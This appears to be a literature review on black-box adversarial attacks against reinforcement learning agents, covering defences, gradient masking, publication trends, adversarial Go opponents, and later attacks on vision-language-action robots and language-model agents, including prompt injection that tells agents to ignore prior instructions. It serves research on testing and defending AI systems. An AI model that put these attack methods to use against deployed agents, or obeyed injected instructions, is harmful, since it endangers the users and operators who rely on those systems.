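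The budgets are much smaller than they look because each one has to cover the whole episode. Changing every pixel of a single 84 by 84 frame by one brightness level (1/255) has an $L_2$ length of 84. In Pong, CAMP's improvement was most noticeable for budgets of about 11 to 64 on the same scale. A certificate at 64 therefore doesn't cover that change to even one frame, whereas the attacks on RoadRunner could change every frame by that much.

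Wang and colleagues also attacked their agents with PGD, and the agents' returns stayed above the certified minimum. This may be partly because the certificate has to allow for the worst case. The attack also used its budget from the first step instead of saving it for critical moments, so a better-timed attack would probably bring returns closer to that minimum.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing from the average return to an exponential utility, which can give bad episodes more weight. This could matter for a robot that usually performs well but occasionally crashes. The certificate again applies only to the policy with noise added, so removing the noise to improve performance also removes the guarantee.

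### Detecting altered inputs

A detector flags suspicious inputs without changing the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives each time step an uncertainty score and flags the steps with unusual scores. It targets backdoors, the hidden triggers that some poisoning attacks plant, and its tests include triggers added to the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

A perturbation used against a cleanly trained agent is probably harder to detect than a backdoor, because it can be different on every frame and the agent has no planted response for a detector to find. Chen and colleagues tested a detector against their attack on teams of agents, and it caught random noise much more reliably than the attack.

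False alarms also limit detectors. At 15 decisions a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames raises a false alarm about every seven seconds. The agent needs a safe response to each alarm, but if a car stopped every time, an attacker could easily stop it by triggering the detector. A useful test would therefore report the agent's return with the detector running, with and without an attack, as tests of the other defences do.

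### Harmful changes that are easy to find

All these defences except detection rely on a budget, usually a cap on how far each input can change. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Ezgi Korkmaz argues that such a budget excludes many harmful changes, which an attacker can find without gradients or any knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz altered whole Atari screens by changing their brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating or shifting them, tilting the perspective, or adding compression artefacts.

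The table compares some of these changes with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the agent's network. An impact of 0 means the agent kept its normal score, and 1 means its score fell to the minimum.

| Game | Change | Impact | Carlini-Wagner impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| JamesBond | Shift by one pixel | 0.865 | 0.451 |
| Pong | Blur over 3 by 3 pixels | 1.000 | 0.995 |
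| Riverraid | Perspective tilt, corners moving at most two pixels | 0.968 | 0.928 |
| TimePilot | Brightness and contrast | 0.663 | 0.567 |

Many of the changed images were also closer to the original than the Carlini-Wagner images were, according to a similarity measure designed to match human perception. In Pong, the blurred screen was at a distance of 0.035 from the original, and the Carlini-Wagner screen was at 0.613.

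The comparison favours the simple changes a little. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action, whether or not the new action is harmful, so it isn't the strongest attack on an agent's score. The settings for the simple changes also differ from game to game, and an attacker might need some trial and error to find them. Some settings are drastic, such as the brightness and contrast change in Riverraid, which would turn every pixel below about 115 out of 255 black. But a loose camera mount could cause a rotation of 1.4 degrees.

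Korkmaz also claims, more controversially, that adversarially trained agents are less robust to such changes than ordinary ones, but the evidence is mixed. With the same settings as above, nearly every change ruined all the agents, so there was little to compare. The main exception, blur in BankHeist, contradicted the claim, with an impact of 0.003 on an agent trained with the SA-DQN penalty and 0.983 on an ordinary agent.

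The claim rests mainly on tests that varied the size of the change. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20, the adversarially trained agent collapsed and the ordinary agent was almost unaffected. These changes are larger than the defence is meant to withstand if the agent trained with the usual budget of 1/255, because even the smallest moves every pixel about three times that far. But the result suggests that the training made the agent worse at handling brightness changes that an ordinary agent copes with.

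Korkmaz argues that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them protects only against changes of that kind. Later work on defences accepts part of this argument. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite the finding that robust agents remain vulnerable to changes that don't depend on the policy, and Belaire and colleagues use it to argue against training for particular perturbations. But Li's Atari tests use only small pixel changes computed from the agent's network.

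### What black-box attacks add to a test

A defence can make an attack fail by making the gradient useless, while leaving the agent just as vulnerable. Suppose an agent rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before using it. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and FGSM can't use it to choose how to change the input. A query attack that changes an input by 0.1 still changes the rounded value by 0.1, and can measure the effect on the agent's scores.

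*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines this problem, called gradient masking, as any reduction in the usefulness of a model's gradients, whether deliberate or not. It also lists warning signs: many-step attacks do no better than one-step attacks, attacks that use the model's weights do no better than black-box attacks, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that having the weights should never be a disadvantage, because an attacker who has them can also run any black-box attack.

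Such comparisons have exposed weak defences for image classifiers. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), black-box attacks did more damage to two existing defences, SODEF and CAAA, than AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, did. The black-box attack was Square Attack for one defence and RayS, a hard-label attack, for the other.

Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test their agents with a query search, but their results for Ant allow a similar comparison between PA-AD, which uses the agent's gradients, and Zhang's learned attacker, which doesn't. SA-PPO is the PPO version of the SA-DQN defence, and WocaR trains the agent with an estimate of its worst-case return.

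| Ant agent | Return under Zhang's attacker | Return under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 4,227 | 2,355 |
| WocaR | 1,868 | 1,830 |
| RADIAL | 2,364 | 3,261 |
| CAR | 3,099 | 3,911 |

The attacker without the weights did more damage to RADIAL and CAR, which is one of the warning signs of masking but not proof of it. Learned attackers vary a lot between training runs, so PA-AD may have trained badly against these two agents. A poorly chosen loss can also produce this result, as it probably did when SimBA beat PGD on *SEBA*'s undefended robots.

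A direct check on Ant would take only 222 queries, two for each of the agent's 111 inputs, to measure how its output responds when each input moves up or down by the full perturbation budget. If those responses disagree with the computed gradient, a gradient attack is likely to be a poor test of that agent.

A failed black-box attack, however, is weak evidence that an agent is robust. Someone who tested Sun's undefended Pong agent only with Zhang's attacker might have called it robust, but PA-AD defeated it completely with the same budget. Black-box tests are therefore most useful alongside white-box ones.

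### Can the results be compared?

Results from different papers are hard to compare even when the task has the same name. Without an attack, the ordinary HalfCheetah agent scored 5,048 in Li's experiments, 7,117 in Zhang's and 9,745 in Nie's. CAR's score of 4,860 under attack is about 96% of Li's figure but only about 50% of Nie's.

The budgets vary even more, differing roughly 150-fold between Sun's and *SEBA*'s tests on Pong. On HalfCheetah, Li's team let each of the 17 inputs change by up to 0.15, which allows a combined change with a Euclidean length of 0.62, while Schott's team trained their reward-preserving agents with a main limit of 0.3 on that length. These two limits are comparable only if both teams scale the sensor readings in the same way.

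Defence papers often include a noise baseline. For the ordinary Ant agent, noise lowered the return only from 5,381 to 5,329, so the attacks that made the return negative clearly exploited a specific weakness. But the baseline uses uniform noise, and a fixed pattern that uses the full perturbation budget, like the Hadamard attack's, would be a harder test.

Testing tools can make the missing comparisons easier to run. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) released *Gimitest*, an open-source program that wraps around an environment and runs the user's code before and after each step. A tester can use it to alter observations for a black-box attack, read the policy's internals for a white-box attack, and log everything that happens. It works with single agents and teams in the widely used Gymnasium and PettingZoo environments, but it can't yet run tests in parallel.

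*Gimitest* leaves the choice of agents, budgets and attacks to the user, so two teams could use it and get results that can't be compared. Its one demonstration of an adversarial attack uses FGSM, which relies on the agent's gradients, on Mountain Car. Gross and colleagues also treat random noise as a special type of attack. That is reasonable when the aim is to find faults, but the two need to be kept separate to measure how much an attacker's method contributes.

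A shared benchmark for black-box attacks would have to fix the agents, the budget, the number of queries and the noise baseline. The black-box attacks described so far each used their own settings. The nearest equivalent for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which combines several gradient attacks with Square Attack, as *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes. Wang and colleagues used one of its gradient attacks to test their smoothed agents. Square Attack would run on their DQN agents with little change, since it needs only a score for each action.

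## Has the literature thinned out?

Papers on black-box attacks probably make up a smaller share of adversarial research than they once did, but known attacks of this kind appeared at least as often in 2025 and 2026 as in 2017 to 2019. There may have been a lull in between. New ideas are still appearing, and it is untested whether fewer of the papers reach leading venues.

### Papers per year

The table below counts papers whose main contribution is an attack that perturbs the observations or actions of a trained agent with fixed weights, if at least one version of the attack works without access to the weights or gradients. Each paper counts once, in the year it was first released. The table excludes poisoning attacks and attacks in which another player in the game learns to beat the agent through its own moves. It includes only the attacks described so far, which did not come from a systematic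 search, so every figure is a minimum.

| Year | Papers that meet the rule | Count | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Huang | 1 | Behzadan and Munir (mainly poisoning) |
| 2018 | None found | 0 | |
| 2019 | Inkawhich; Qu; Russo and Proutiere; Xiao; Zhao | 5 | |
| 2020 | Lee (targeted action attack) | 1 | |
| 2021 | None found | 0 | Zhang (attacker built mainly for training agents) |
| 2022 | Yu and Sun | 1 | |
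| 2023 | None found | 0 | Korkmaz (simple changes to the whole screen) |
| 2024 | None found | 0 | Yamabe (attack and defence together) |
| 2025 | Andam; Chen; *SEBA* | 3 | |
| 2026, to early December | *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*; Fan | 2 | |

The first three years average two papers a year, and the period since January 2025 averages about 2.6. The five years in between have only two papers altogether. The impression of decline depends heavily on the starting point, because five of the first six papers came out in 2019 and every later year looks thin by comparison.

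The lull may be partly an illusion. Papers from the middle years are the easiest to miss, because later papers keep citing the pioneers and searches for the latest work find the newest ones. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes its scope as representative work from 2021 to 2025, lists 14 works that involve states or observations. Some of these could well belong in the table, although the list includes at least one paper from 2019 and many of the attacks may need the agent's weights. Including the borderline cases also narrows the gap, raising the total for 2020 to 2024 from two to five and the total for 2017 to 2019 only from six to seven.

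Missing papers could still change the comparison between the early years and the present. However, the present rate would be lower only if more of the missing papers came from 2017 to 2019 than from the past two years. That is possible, but nothing in the known papers suggests it.

### The share of adversarial research

A topic can keep its yearly output and still shrink as a share of a growing field. The best-known record of the whole field is Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University has continued the list with papers posted on arXiv since then, and had added 2,806 by September 1, 2026.

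That is about 2,900 papers a year. Spread over the years since 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, the original entries average roughly 1,200 a year. The field was young in 2017 to 2019, so it probably produced no more than this average then. Its annual output has therefore grown to at least 2.4 times its early level, while the known rate of black-box attacks on agents has risen only from 2 to 2.6 a year. By this estimate, their share of the field's papers has fallen by almost half. The estimate is based on 11 papers, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

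The continuation also gives a rough idea of the present share. The table counts the continuation's titles from February to August 2026. The third column counts attacks on reinforcement learning agents, regardless of how much access to the agent they need. The fourth counts attacks on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Both columns leave out backdoors, poisoning, privacy attacks, defences and benchmarks.

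| Month in 2026 | Papers on the list | Attacks on reinforcement learning agents | Attacks on vision-language-action models |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 231 | 2 | 0 |
| March | 248 | 1 | 1 |
| April | 241 | 0 | 2 |
| May | 341 | 3 | 2 |
| June | 295 | 0 | 1 |
| July | 220 | 0 | 0 |
| August | 226 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1,802 | 6 | 9 |

Six titles, about 0.3% of the total, concern attacks on reinforcement learning agents. Four of them name reinforcement learning. The other two, *Finding the Weakest Link* and *WMAttack*, probably concern such agents but describe their targets as multi-agent communications and world-model agents. Attacks on vision-language-action models are 1.5 times as common, and another nine titles mention these models in connection with defences, backdoors, privacy or general robustness.

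All six papers on attacking reinforcement learning agents came in the first four of the seven months. If they were scattered at random among the 1,802 papers, this would happen about one time in 24. This is weak evidence of a recent drop, because the seven months could be divided in many ways and this division stands out only in hindsight. Conference deadlines may also bunch papers together, and both these six papers and the whole list peaked in May.

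Counting all the attacks on reinforcement learning agents in the original list could show whether their share of papers has fallen. At the 2026 rate, the list's 13,697 entries would include about 46. Finding 70 would be only weak evidence of a fall, because at that higher rate a sample of 1,802 papers would still contain six or fewer about one time in five. Finding 100 would be good evidence, because the chance would then be only about one in 40.

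### What the titles hide

None of the six titles shows whether the attacker has the agent's weights. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* and *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (an earlier title for the attack by Fan and colleagues) are known to include black-box attacks, so between two and six of the papers do.

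Titles can also omit the type of agent. *CCLab* tests learned and conventional systems for controlling internet congestion, and *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* is about managing mobile networks. Researchers use reinforcement learning for both tasks, but neither title mentions it. Other titles refer to "visuomotor policies" or "robotic diffusion policies", and those papers can't be assigned to either column of the table without more information about how the robots were trained.

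A classifier chose the papers, which may introduce a bias. It uses the words in each paper to estimate how likely the paper is to belong on Carlini's list, and the continuation includes every paper that scores at least 40%. In tests on papers it hadn't seen, it ranked a listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. That is excellent on average, but it could still miss many papers on a small topic with its own vocabulary. Two of the six attacks on reinforcement learning agents scored below 70%, and one attack on a vision-language-action model, which alters the written instructions, scored only 42%. Similar papers may have scored just below the cut-off.

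The classifier also accepts many papers on other kinds of attack, including chatbot jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in web pages and ways to overload web servers. This makes the share of attacks on agents look smaller than it would on a list restricted to perturbations, but it affects comparisons over time only if the proportion of these papers has changed.

A second list could help with part of this problem. Waseda University's *New pages* announced a list of papers on the security of self-driving cars, drones, robots and other physical systems. It goes back to 2013, so it covers the earlier years that the continuation lacks. But it groups papers by type of machine, so someone would still have to read them to find out which machines use reinforcement learning and what each attacker needs to know.

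### Growth in the wider field

The strongest evidence against a decline concerns reinforcement learning security as a whole. In 2021, Demontis and colleagues described this literature as growing rapidly and set out to categorise all of it, finding more than 50 papers. Their total includes poisoning attacks and defences, so it is much broader than the count of black-box attacks above.

The continuation of Carlini's list allows a rough comparison with that total. From February to August 2026, it includes at least 15 titles that mention reinforcement learning and concern attacks, poisoning, backdoors, defences or benchmarks, or about 26 a year. If the papers in the 2021 survey date mostly from 2017 to 2021, they average a little over 10 a year. The two sources have different selection methods, and an automated search may find obscure papers that the survey missed. Still, the comparison suggests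 growth and would be hard to reconcile with a general collapse of interest.

The growth may not extend to attacks on trained agents. Only four of the 15 titles concern such attacks, while nine concern defences, including four against backdoors. Someone who follows only new attacks could therefore think the field is shrinking even as it grows. The 2021 survey would need to be sorted in the same way to show whether defences now make up a larger share of the research.

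*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, calls research on the subject "comparatively limited". This is consistent with the growth described in the earlier survey, because a field that goes from 10 papers a year to 26 has grown quickly but is still tiny beside one that produces 2,900. The 2025 survey also says that the robustness and security of deep reinforcement learning agents are attracting increasing attention from universities and industry.

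Neither statement should carry much weight without figures, because survey writers have reason to present their subject as important and neglected. The 2025 survey says that, to its authors' knowledge, no comprehensive review of attacks and adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning existed, but Demontis and colleagues had published one covering attacks and defences four years earlier and cited three previous surveys of reinforcement learning security.

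### Leading venues

There is no good evidence on whether fewer of these papers reach leading venues. Waseda University's list gives each paper's title, authors and month, but not where it was published, and papers can be posted on arXiv without being accepted by a conference. Chen and colleagues published an attack in the AAAI proceedings, so such work can still reach a major AI conference, but one paper isn't enough to tell whether the number is falling.

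A proper test would count the papers on black-box attacks against deep reinforcement learning agents at the main machine learning conferences each year, using the same inclusion rule throughout. It would also have to cover security and robotics conferences, since a move from one type of venue to another could look like a decline. It would need to report both the number of papers and their share of all accepted papers. If a conference doubles in size but still accepts two such papers a year, their share halves.

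### New ideas

By the end of 2019, researchers had tried the three basic ways of attacking an agent's observations without access to its weights: copying the agent, querying it, and training an attacker against it. Much of the later work refines or combines these. For example, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* describes an attacker that learns from attacks on substitute agents, and Chen and colleagues combine a trained attacker with copies of the agents. If only a new basic approach counts as a new idea, most of the ideas came early.

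That would be true of almost any field, however, because all the basic approaches are still open to the first researchers. Much of the early work also fails that standard. Demontis and colleagues describe attacks on reinforcement learning as strongly inspired by earlier attacks on classifiers. Huang and colleagues, for instance, took FGSM from image classification. If their attack counted as new because the target was new, many later adaptations would count too.

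Recent attacks also use new sources of guidance. Andam and colleagues use disagreement between teammates, and Fan and colleagues use the situations that a safe controller avoids. Neither has a close equivalent in the attacks from 2017 to 2019, which relied mainly on the agent's actions, scores or rewards, or on predicting its next observation. These ideas change what an attacker needs to know, which matters more for a black-box attack than a new way to compute the same perturbation.

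More attacks may also come from image classification. Demontis and colleagues note that researchers had tested only some of the known classifier attacks on reinforcement learning agents. Such methods can be slow to cross over. Square Attack, for example, dates from 2019, but *SEBA* tested it on simulated robots only in November 2025. Other recent work does not use perturbations at all. *When Actions Disappear*, one of the six titles from 2026, concerns an attacker who removes actions from the agent's options instead of altering the action it chooses.

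## What explains the change in research attention?

The best-supported explanation is that much of this work now goes by other names, because researchers attack robots that follow written instructions and software agents built on language models. The growth of research on language models also helps explain why black-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents make up a smaller share of adversarial research. Neither explanation accounts well for the lull between 2020 and 2024. No source measures why researchers chose one topic over another, so the case for each explanation rests on timing, comparisons with neighbouring fields and what researchers say about their own work.

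### Language models

Language models gave people who study attacks a new and very prominent target. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field's focus has shifted to these models. Their observation carries some weight because one of them, Nicholas Carlini, kept the best-known list of papers on adversarial examples. The focus shifted even though, by their account, the older problem of robustness to small perturbations is still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

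They give no figures for the shift, but two reviews of neighbouring topics count papers by year. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) identifies 53 papers that introduce attacks on models for tabular data, such as loan applications or records of network traffic. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) collects papers on automated red teaming, in which software attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses.

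| Year | Papers with new attacks on tabular models | Records in the red-teaming review |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | Not covered |
| 2019 | 5 | Not covered |
| 2020 | 7 | Not covered |
| 2021 | 12 | Not covered |
| 2022 | 8 | 376 |
| 2023 | 11 | 569 |
| 2024 | 9 | 2,043 |
| 2025 | Not covered | 1,352 |

The number of published attacks on tabular models fell most between 2021 and 2022, then rose again in 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so if language models had drawn people away from older topics, the fall should have come later. Over the three years after the peak, the number averaged about nine a year, still more than in any year before 2021. Dyrmishi and colleagues say only that interest in generative AI may have contributed to a relative decline.

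The red-teaming figures are weak evidence of how many papers appeared each year, because they show only how a capped set of search results was spread over the years. They add up to 4,340, exactly the number of records that Srivastava and colleagues kept from the top results of five databases, with at most 1,000 from each. The search terms also included "automated", "adversarial attacks" and "black-box attacks", so the sample may contain some of the attacks on agents that have supposedly become rarer.

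The shift to language models also doesn't match the timing of the lull in attacks on agents, which began in 2020, before chatbots became a major subject of security research, and ended in 2025, when the shift was well under way. It fits the falling share much better, because a field that gains many papers on chatbots will show a smaller share for every older topic, even if nobody changes subject.

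Some researchers did change subject. Xinghua Qu, who led the 2019 work on changing a few pixels in Atari games, co-wrote an August 2026 paper in Waseda University's list on attacking vision-language models. Others work on both topics. Qingqing Ye and Haibo Hu, who co-wrote *SEBA*, appear in the same month's list with a paper on whether language-model agents can write their own defences against injected instructions. Testing this explanation properly would mean following everyone who published a black-box attack on an agent before 2020. If most of them had stopped working on such attacks before 2022, or never took up language models, the explanation would fail.

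### Is the threat plausible?

An attacker who can alter the images a robot's camera sends to its computer can probably do something simpler and more damaging, such as cutting off the images or taking over the motors. If so, few attackers need subtle perturbations, and researchers may have lost interest for that reason.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make this argument about attacks on machine learning in general. Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. In the attack, a doctor or nurse hides one improper access behind a series of others. The attack assumes that this person has the detection model, which the hospital's IT staff would normally control, and knows a week's access log or, in a weaker version, 30% of it. That 30% is about 24,700 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients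 a day would know of about 140. A member of the IT staff might have both the model and the log, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

Gleave (2020) had already raised the problem for agents in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*. Other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera sees, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Gleave calls such direct access to observations "rarely possible". This objection had been published by the time the lull began, but that doesn't show that it caused the lull.

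Searching for a perturbation can also expose an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues ran Square Attack on a classifier of small colour images, and it succeeded in all 100 trials after an average of 63 queries. When they added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50, the attack succeeded in only 24 trials. An attacker can avoid detection by mixing in enough harmless queries, but this takes longer and requires a good guess at how many previous queries the detector checks. The detector might work less well for an agent, because an agent's consecutive observations are normally similar.

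However, some attackers do control what a model receives. In 2018, two fraudsters fed artificial face images to the facial recognition system of China's tax authorities, using a modified phone that bypassed the camera. Eykholt and colleagues count this as a real case of adversarial evasion. The attackers had the phone themselves, so they didn't need to break into anyone else's device. Other attackers could interfere with a sensor from outside, for example by sending false GPS signals. Waseda University's list includes *Banshee*, a July 2026 paper on using sound to make a camera system track the wrong target. An attacker might also intercept messages between a vehicle and a server, which is the case Inkawhich and colleagues considered.

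These examples make crude interference plausible. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could add an exact amount to each of several thousand inputs, because a loudspeaker or radio transmitter offers only a few rough controls.

Attackers can also get around the access problem by changing the scene instead of the image. *Beyond the Patch* (March 2026) does this with a specially designed 3D object. The researchers computed the object's appearance using one robot policy's weights, and they report that it also misled policies with different network designs. Printed versions worked in the real world too, slightly less well than in simulation.

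All five of the black-box papers counted for 2025 and 2026 present attacks that need direct access to observations. If doubts about such access were the main reason for the change, these attacks should have become rare and stayed rare. The doubts may have discouraged researchers in the years between, but they evidently don't now.

### Tests on a walking robot

The best evidence that small errors in observations can matter outside a simulator comes from a four-legged robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking controller that had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. They trained the attacker by reinforcement learning in simulation, without the controller's gradients. It could shift the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and give it misleading speed and turning commands.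 Each of these could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, which ruled out sudden jumps.

The attack made the simulated robot fall and the real robot lose its balance. The researchers stopped the real-world test before the robot hit the ground. When they reduced the limit on orientation errors to 2 degrees, the attack failed in simulation and on the real robot.

The 3-degree limit is realistic because the robot's ordinary orientation errors reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. A check for implausible readings would probably miss an attack within that limit, and an unlucky combination of errors and commands could cause a fall without any attacker. In simulation, the attacker failed when it could use only one of three methods (orientation errors, commands or small pushes on the feet) but succeeded with any two.

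Attacks can also be useful for testing even if nobody would carry them out. Shi and colleagues put a simpler controller through four standard tests with random pushes, and it didn't fall in 1,000 trials. A trained attacker with the same limit on force made it fall every time. They then invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the controller in a simulator, and only three toppled it in the five minutes they had.

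The choice of reward mattered more here than in Atari games. Most of the learned attackers described earlier receive the agent's reward with the sign reversed. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly but not to make it fall. It learned to cause falls only when they penalised it for as long as the robot stayed up. Extra rewards for tilting and shaking the robot's body sped up training but weren't necessary. The agent's loss of return is therefore not always a good measure of how dangerous an attack is.

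They also used the attack to improve the controller. They trained it further, replacing random disturbances with the attacker in 5% of cases. The robot then withstood newly trained attackers, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the controller followed commands about as accurately as before.

This paper appears to meet the inclusion rule for the yearly counts, which would raise the 2024 figure from zero to one. It is easy to miss because its title describes a robustness assessment and it uses "black box" to mean a controller that even its developers can't fully explain. Other robotics papers may be missing for similar reasons, in which case the lull was smaller than it looks. Fan and colleagues have since also tested their attack on a physical mobile robot.

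### White-box tests as the worst case

A developer who wants to know how badly an agent can fail already has its weights, and white-box attacks are usually stronger and need fewer queries. The classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues tested show how large the difference can be:

| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Under PGD (has the weights) | Under Square Attack (queries only) |
|---|---|---|---|
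| Ordinary training | 93% | 2% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 52% | 81% |

Anyone who tested the second classifier with Square Attack alone would have concluded that it was almost immune. Researchers who mainly want to test defences therefore have good reason to focus on white-box attacks.

*When Alignment Fails* (2025), a paper on robots that follow written instructions, uses white-box access to evaluate the worst case but describes black-box attacks as the most realistic threat to robots in use. A white-box test therefore can't replace a black-box test for measuring what an outsider could do, and it can also mislead when a defence masks the gradient.

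Some white-box work on agents continued through the lull. PA-AD and the universal perturbations of Tekgul and Marchal date from 2021, and RAT from 2024. These three papers give a little support to the explanation that researchers preferred white-box attacks, but they aren't enough to show it.

The bigger problem is that the argument for white-box testing was just as good in 2017, so it can explain why black-box attacks on agents have never been common, but not why they would become rarer. Researchers in other areas have also developed black-box attacks despite that argument. Of the 61 attacks on tabular models that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 32 are black-box, 23 are white-box and six fall in between. Outsiders often have to use black-box attacks on language models, because companies keep the weights of many leading models private.

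Counting the white-box attacks on agents published each year since 2017 would test this explanation. If they declined at the same time as black-box attacks, a preference for white-box testing can't be the cause.

### Opponents instead of perturbations

An adversarial opponent is another player in the same environment, trained to behave in ways that make an agent lose. It doesn't need to tamper with the agent's sensors, because the agent observes it during normal play. Researchers who found perturbations unrealistic could therefore study attacks on the same agents without explaining how the attacker gained access to the sensors.

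Gleave describes experiments with simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. The adversarial blocker makes the runner move badly by flailing on the ground, without ever standing up or touching the runner. Training such an opponent took less than 3% as many steps as training the agent it faced.

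To find out why this worked, the researchers replaced the opponent's position in the agents' observations with a fixed value. The agents then did worse against normal opponents, as expected, but much better against adversarial ones. The harm must therefore have come from what the agents saw of the opponent's body, not from physical contact. In this respect, an adversarial opponent is an observation attack, but every observation it causes is physically possible.

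The researchers trained the agent further, half of the time against the adversarial opponent, and it became robust to that opponent. When they repeated the attack, they found a new opponent that beat the retrained agent by tripping it. Gleave regards this as progress because tripping an agent is harder than lying on the floor, as the first opponent had done.

The best-known example is an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games while KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. The opponent is weak by normal standards and wins by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. Human experts have learned to use the same strategy. During training, the opponent could query KataGo's network but not compute its gradients, so this is a black-box attack in the sense used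 here. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

The timing fits this explanation better than most, because these results came out around the start of the lull and during it. But adversarial opponents can replace perturbations only where another player shares the environment, so they don't apply to a drone with a faulty sensor or a robot working alone. There is also no count of papers on adversarial opponents to compare with the drop in papers on perturbations. Because that drop is only a few papers, five or six papers a year on adversarial opponents would be enough to make the explanation credible, though one or two would be too few.

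### The same work under other names

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, attacked six vision-language-action models by editing the written instruction that tells the robot what to do. Their attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It can misspell a word, for example by turning "pick" into "plck", replace the word, or add a clause. The robot then carries out the edited instruction in a simulator, and the attacker's reward is

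$$R = R_{\text{harm}} - \lambda P$$

where $R_{\text{harm}}$ compares the result with a run on the original instruction, and $P$ rises with the number of characters changed and editing steps taken. The attacker doesn't use the target's gradients.

On a benchmark of household tasks, attacks aimed at making the robot fail reduced task success by 20.6% on average. Attacks aimed at wasting time lengthened the robot's action sequence by 55%, and attacks aimed at safety raised violations such as collisions by 33%. Wu and colleagues' attacker needed about half as many character changes as strong attackers based on GPT models. Random misspellings of the same length would also be a useful baseline, for the same reason that attacks on observations need a comparison with noise.

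Much of this resembles the learned attackers of 2019 to 2021. The target's weights are fixed, the attacker learns from the results of its attempts, and a budget limits how much it can change. But the budget now applies to characters instead of brightness levels, and the attacker edits the instruction only once, before the robot moves, so it no longer has to finish its search between frames.

Researchers have also applied query methods to vision-language-action models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) places a patch in the scene to make OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, produce an action the attacker chooses. The researchers found no comparable query-only attack on OpenVLA, so they made one for comparison by combining an existing white-box attack with NES, an older method that estimates a gradient from a model's responses to random changes. They also tested their patches on a real robot arm.

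Software agents built on language models are a more distant case. They read web pages, emails and files, and act through software tools. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text the agent will read. Most of these attacks use handwritten instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore what it was told before. Rando and colleagues say these often work.

More systematic attacks also succeed against language models. Srivastava and colleagues report that attackers who adapted to each defence got past a broad set of recent defences more than 90% of the time. In fixed tests, almost no successful attacks had been reported against the same defences. The figure isn't purely a black-box result, because some of the attackers used gradients while others used reinforcement learning or search. It also covers language models in general rather than agents in particular.

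Language-model agents resemble reinforcement learning agents mainly in that they act on observations an attacker can influence. Attackers can reach those observations much more easily, because anyone can publish a web page or send an email. The number of queries still matters. *Fair ASR*, an August 2026 paper in Waseda University's list, compares black-box attacks on chatbots under equal limits on calls to the target. The mathematics of small perturbations applies less well to text, which changes in whole characters or words and has no agreed limit on what counts as a small change. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do.

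Far more research now addresses the security of language-model agents than perturbation attacks on trained reinforcement learning agents. Waseda University's list has 226 titles from August 2026. At least 20 concern the security of language-model agents, including attacks, defences and benchmarks, and none clearly concerns a perturbation attack on a trained reinforcement learning agent.

It is less clear that one line of research grew out of the other. *SABER* reviews earlier attacks on language models, on robots that use them and on vision-language-action models, but not the perturbation attacks on Atari agents or simulated robots. Wu and colleagues may have arrived at a similar method independently. If most papers on the newer systems neither cite nor use the older attacks, then a new field has developed alongside the old one, and it is too strong to say that the older research "continues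 under other names".

The explanation is better supported for robots such as the one Shi and colleagues attacked, because these run on policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Patch* is probably another such case, because its attack was developed on a policy that used PPO, although the title mentions "visuomotor policies".

### Did the borrowed ideas run out?

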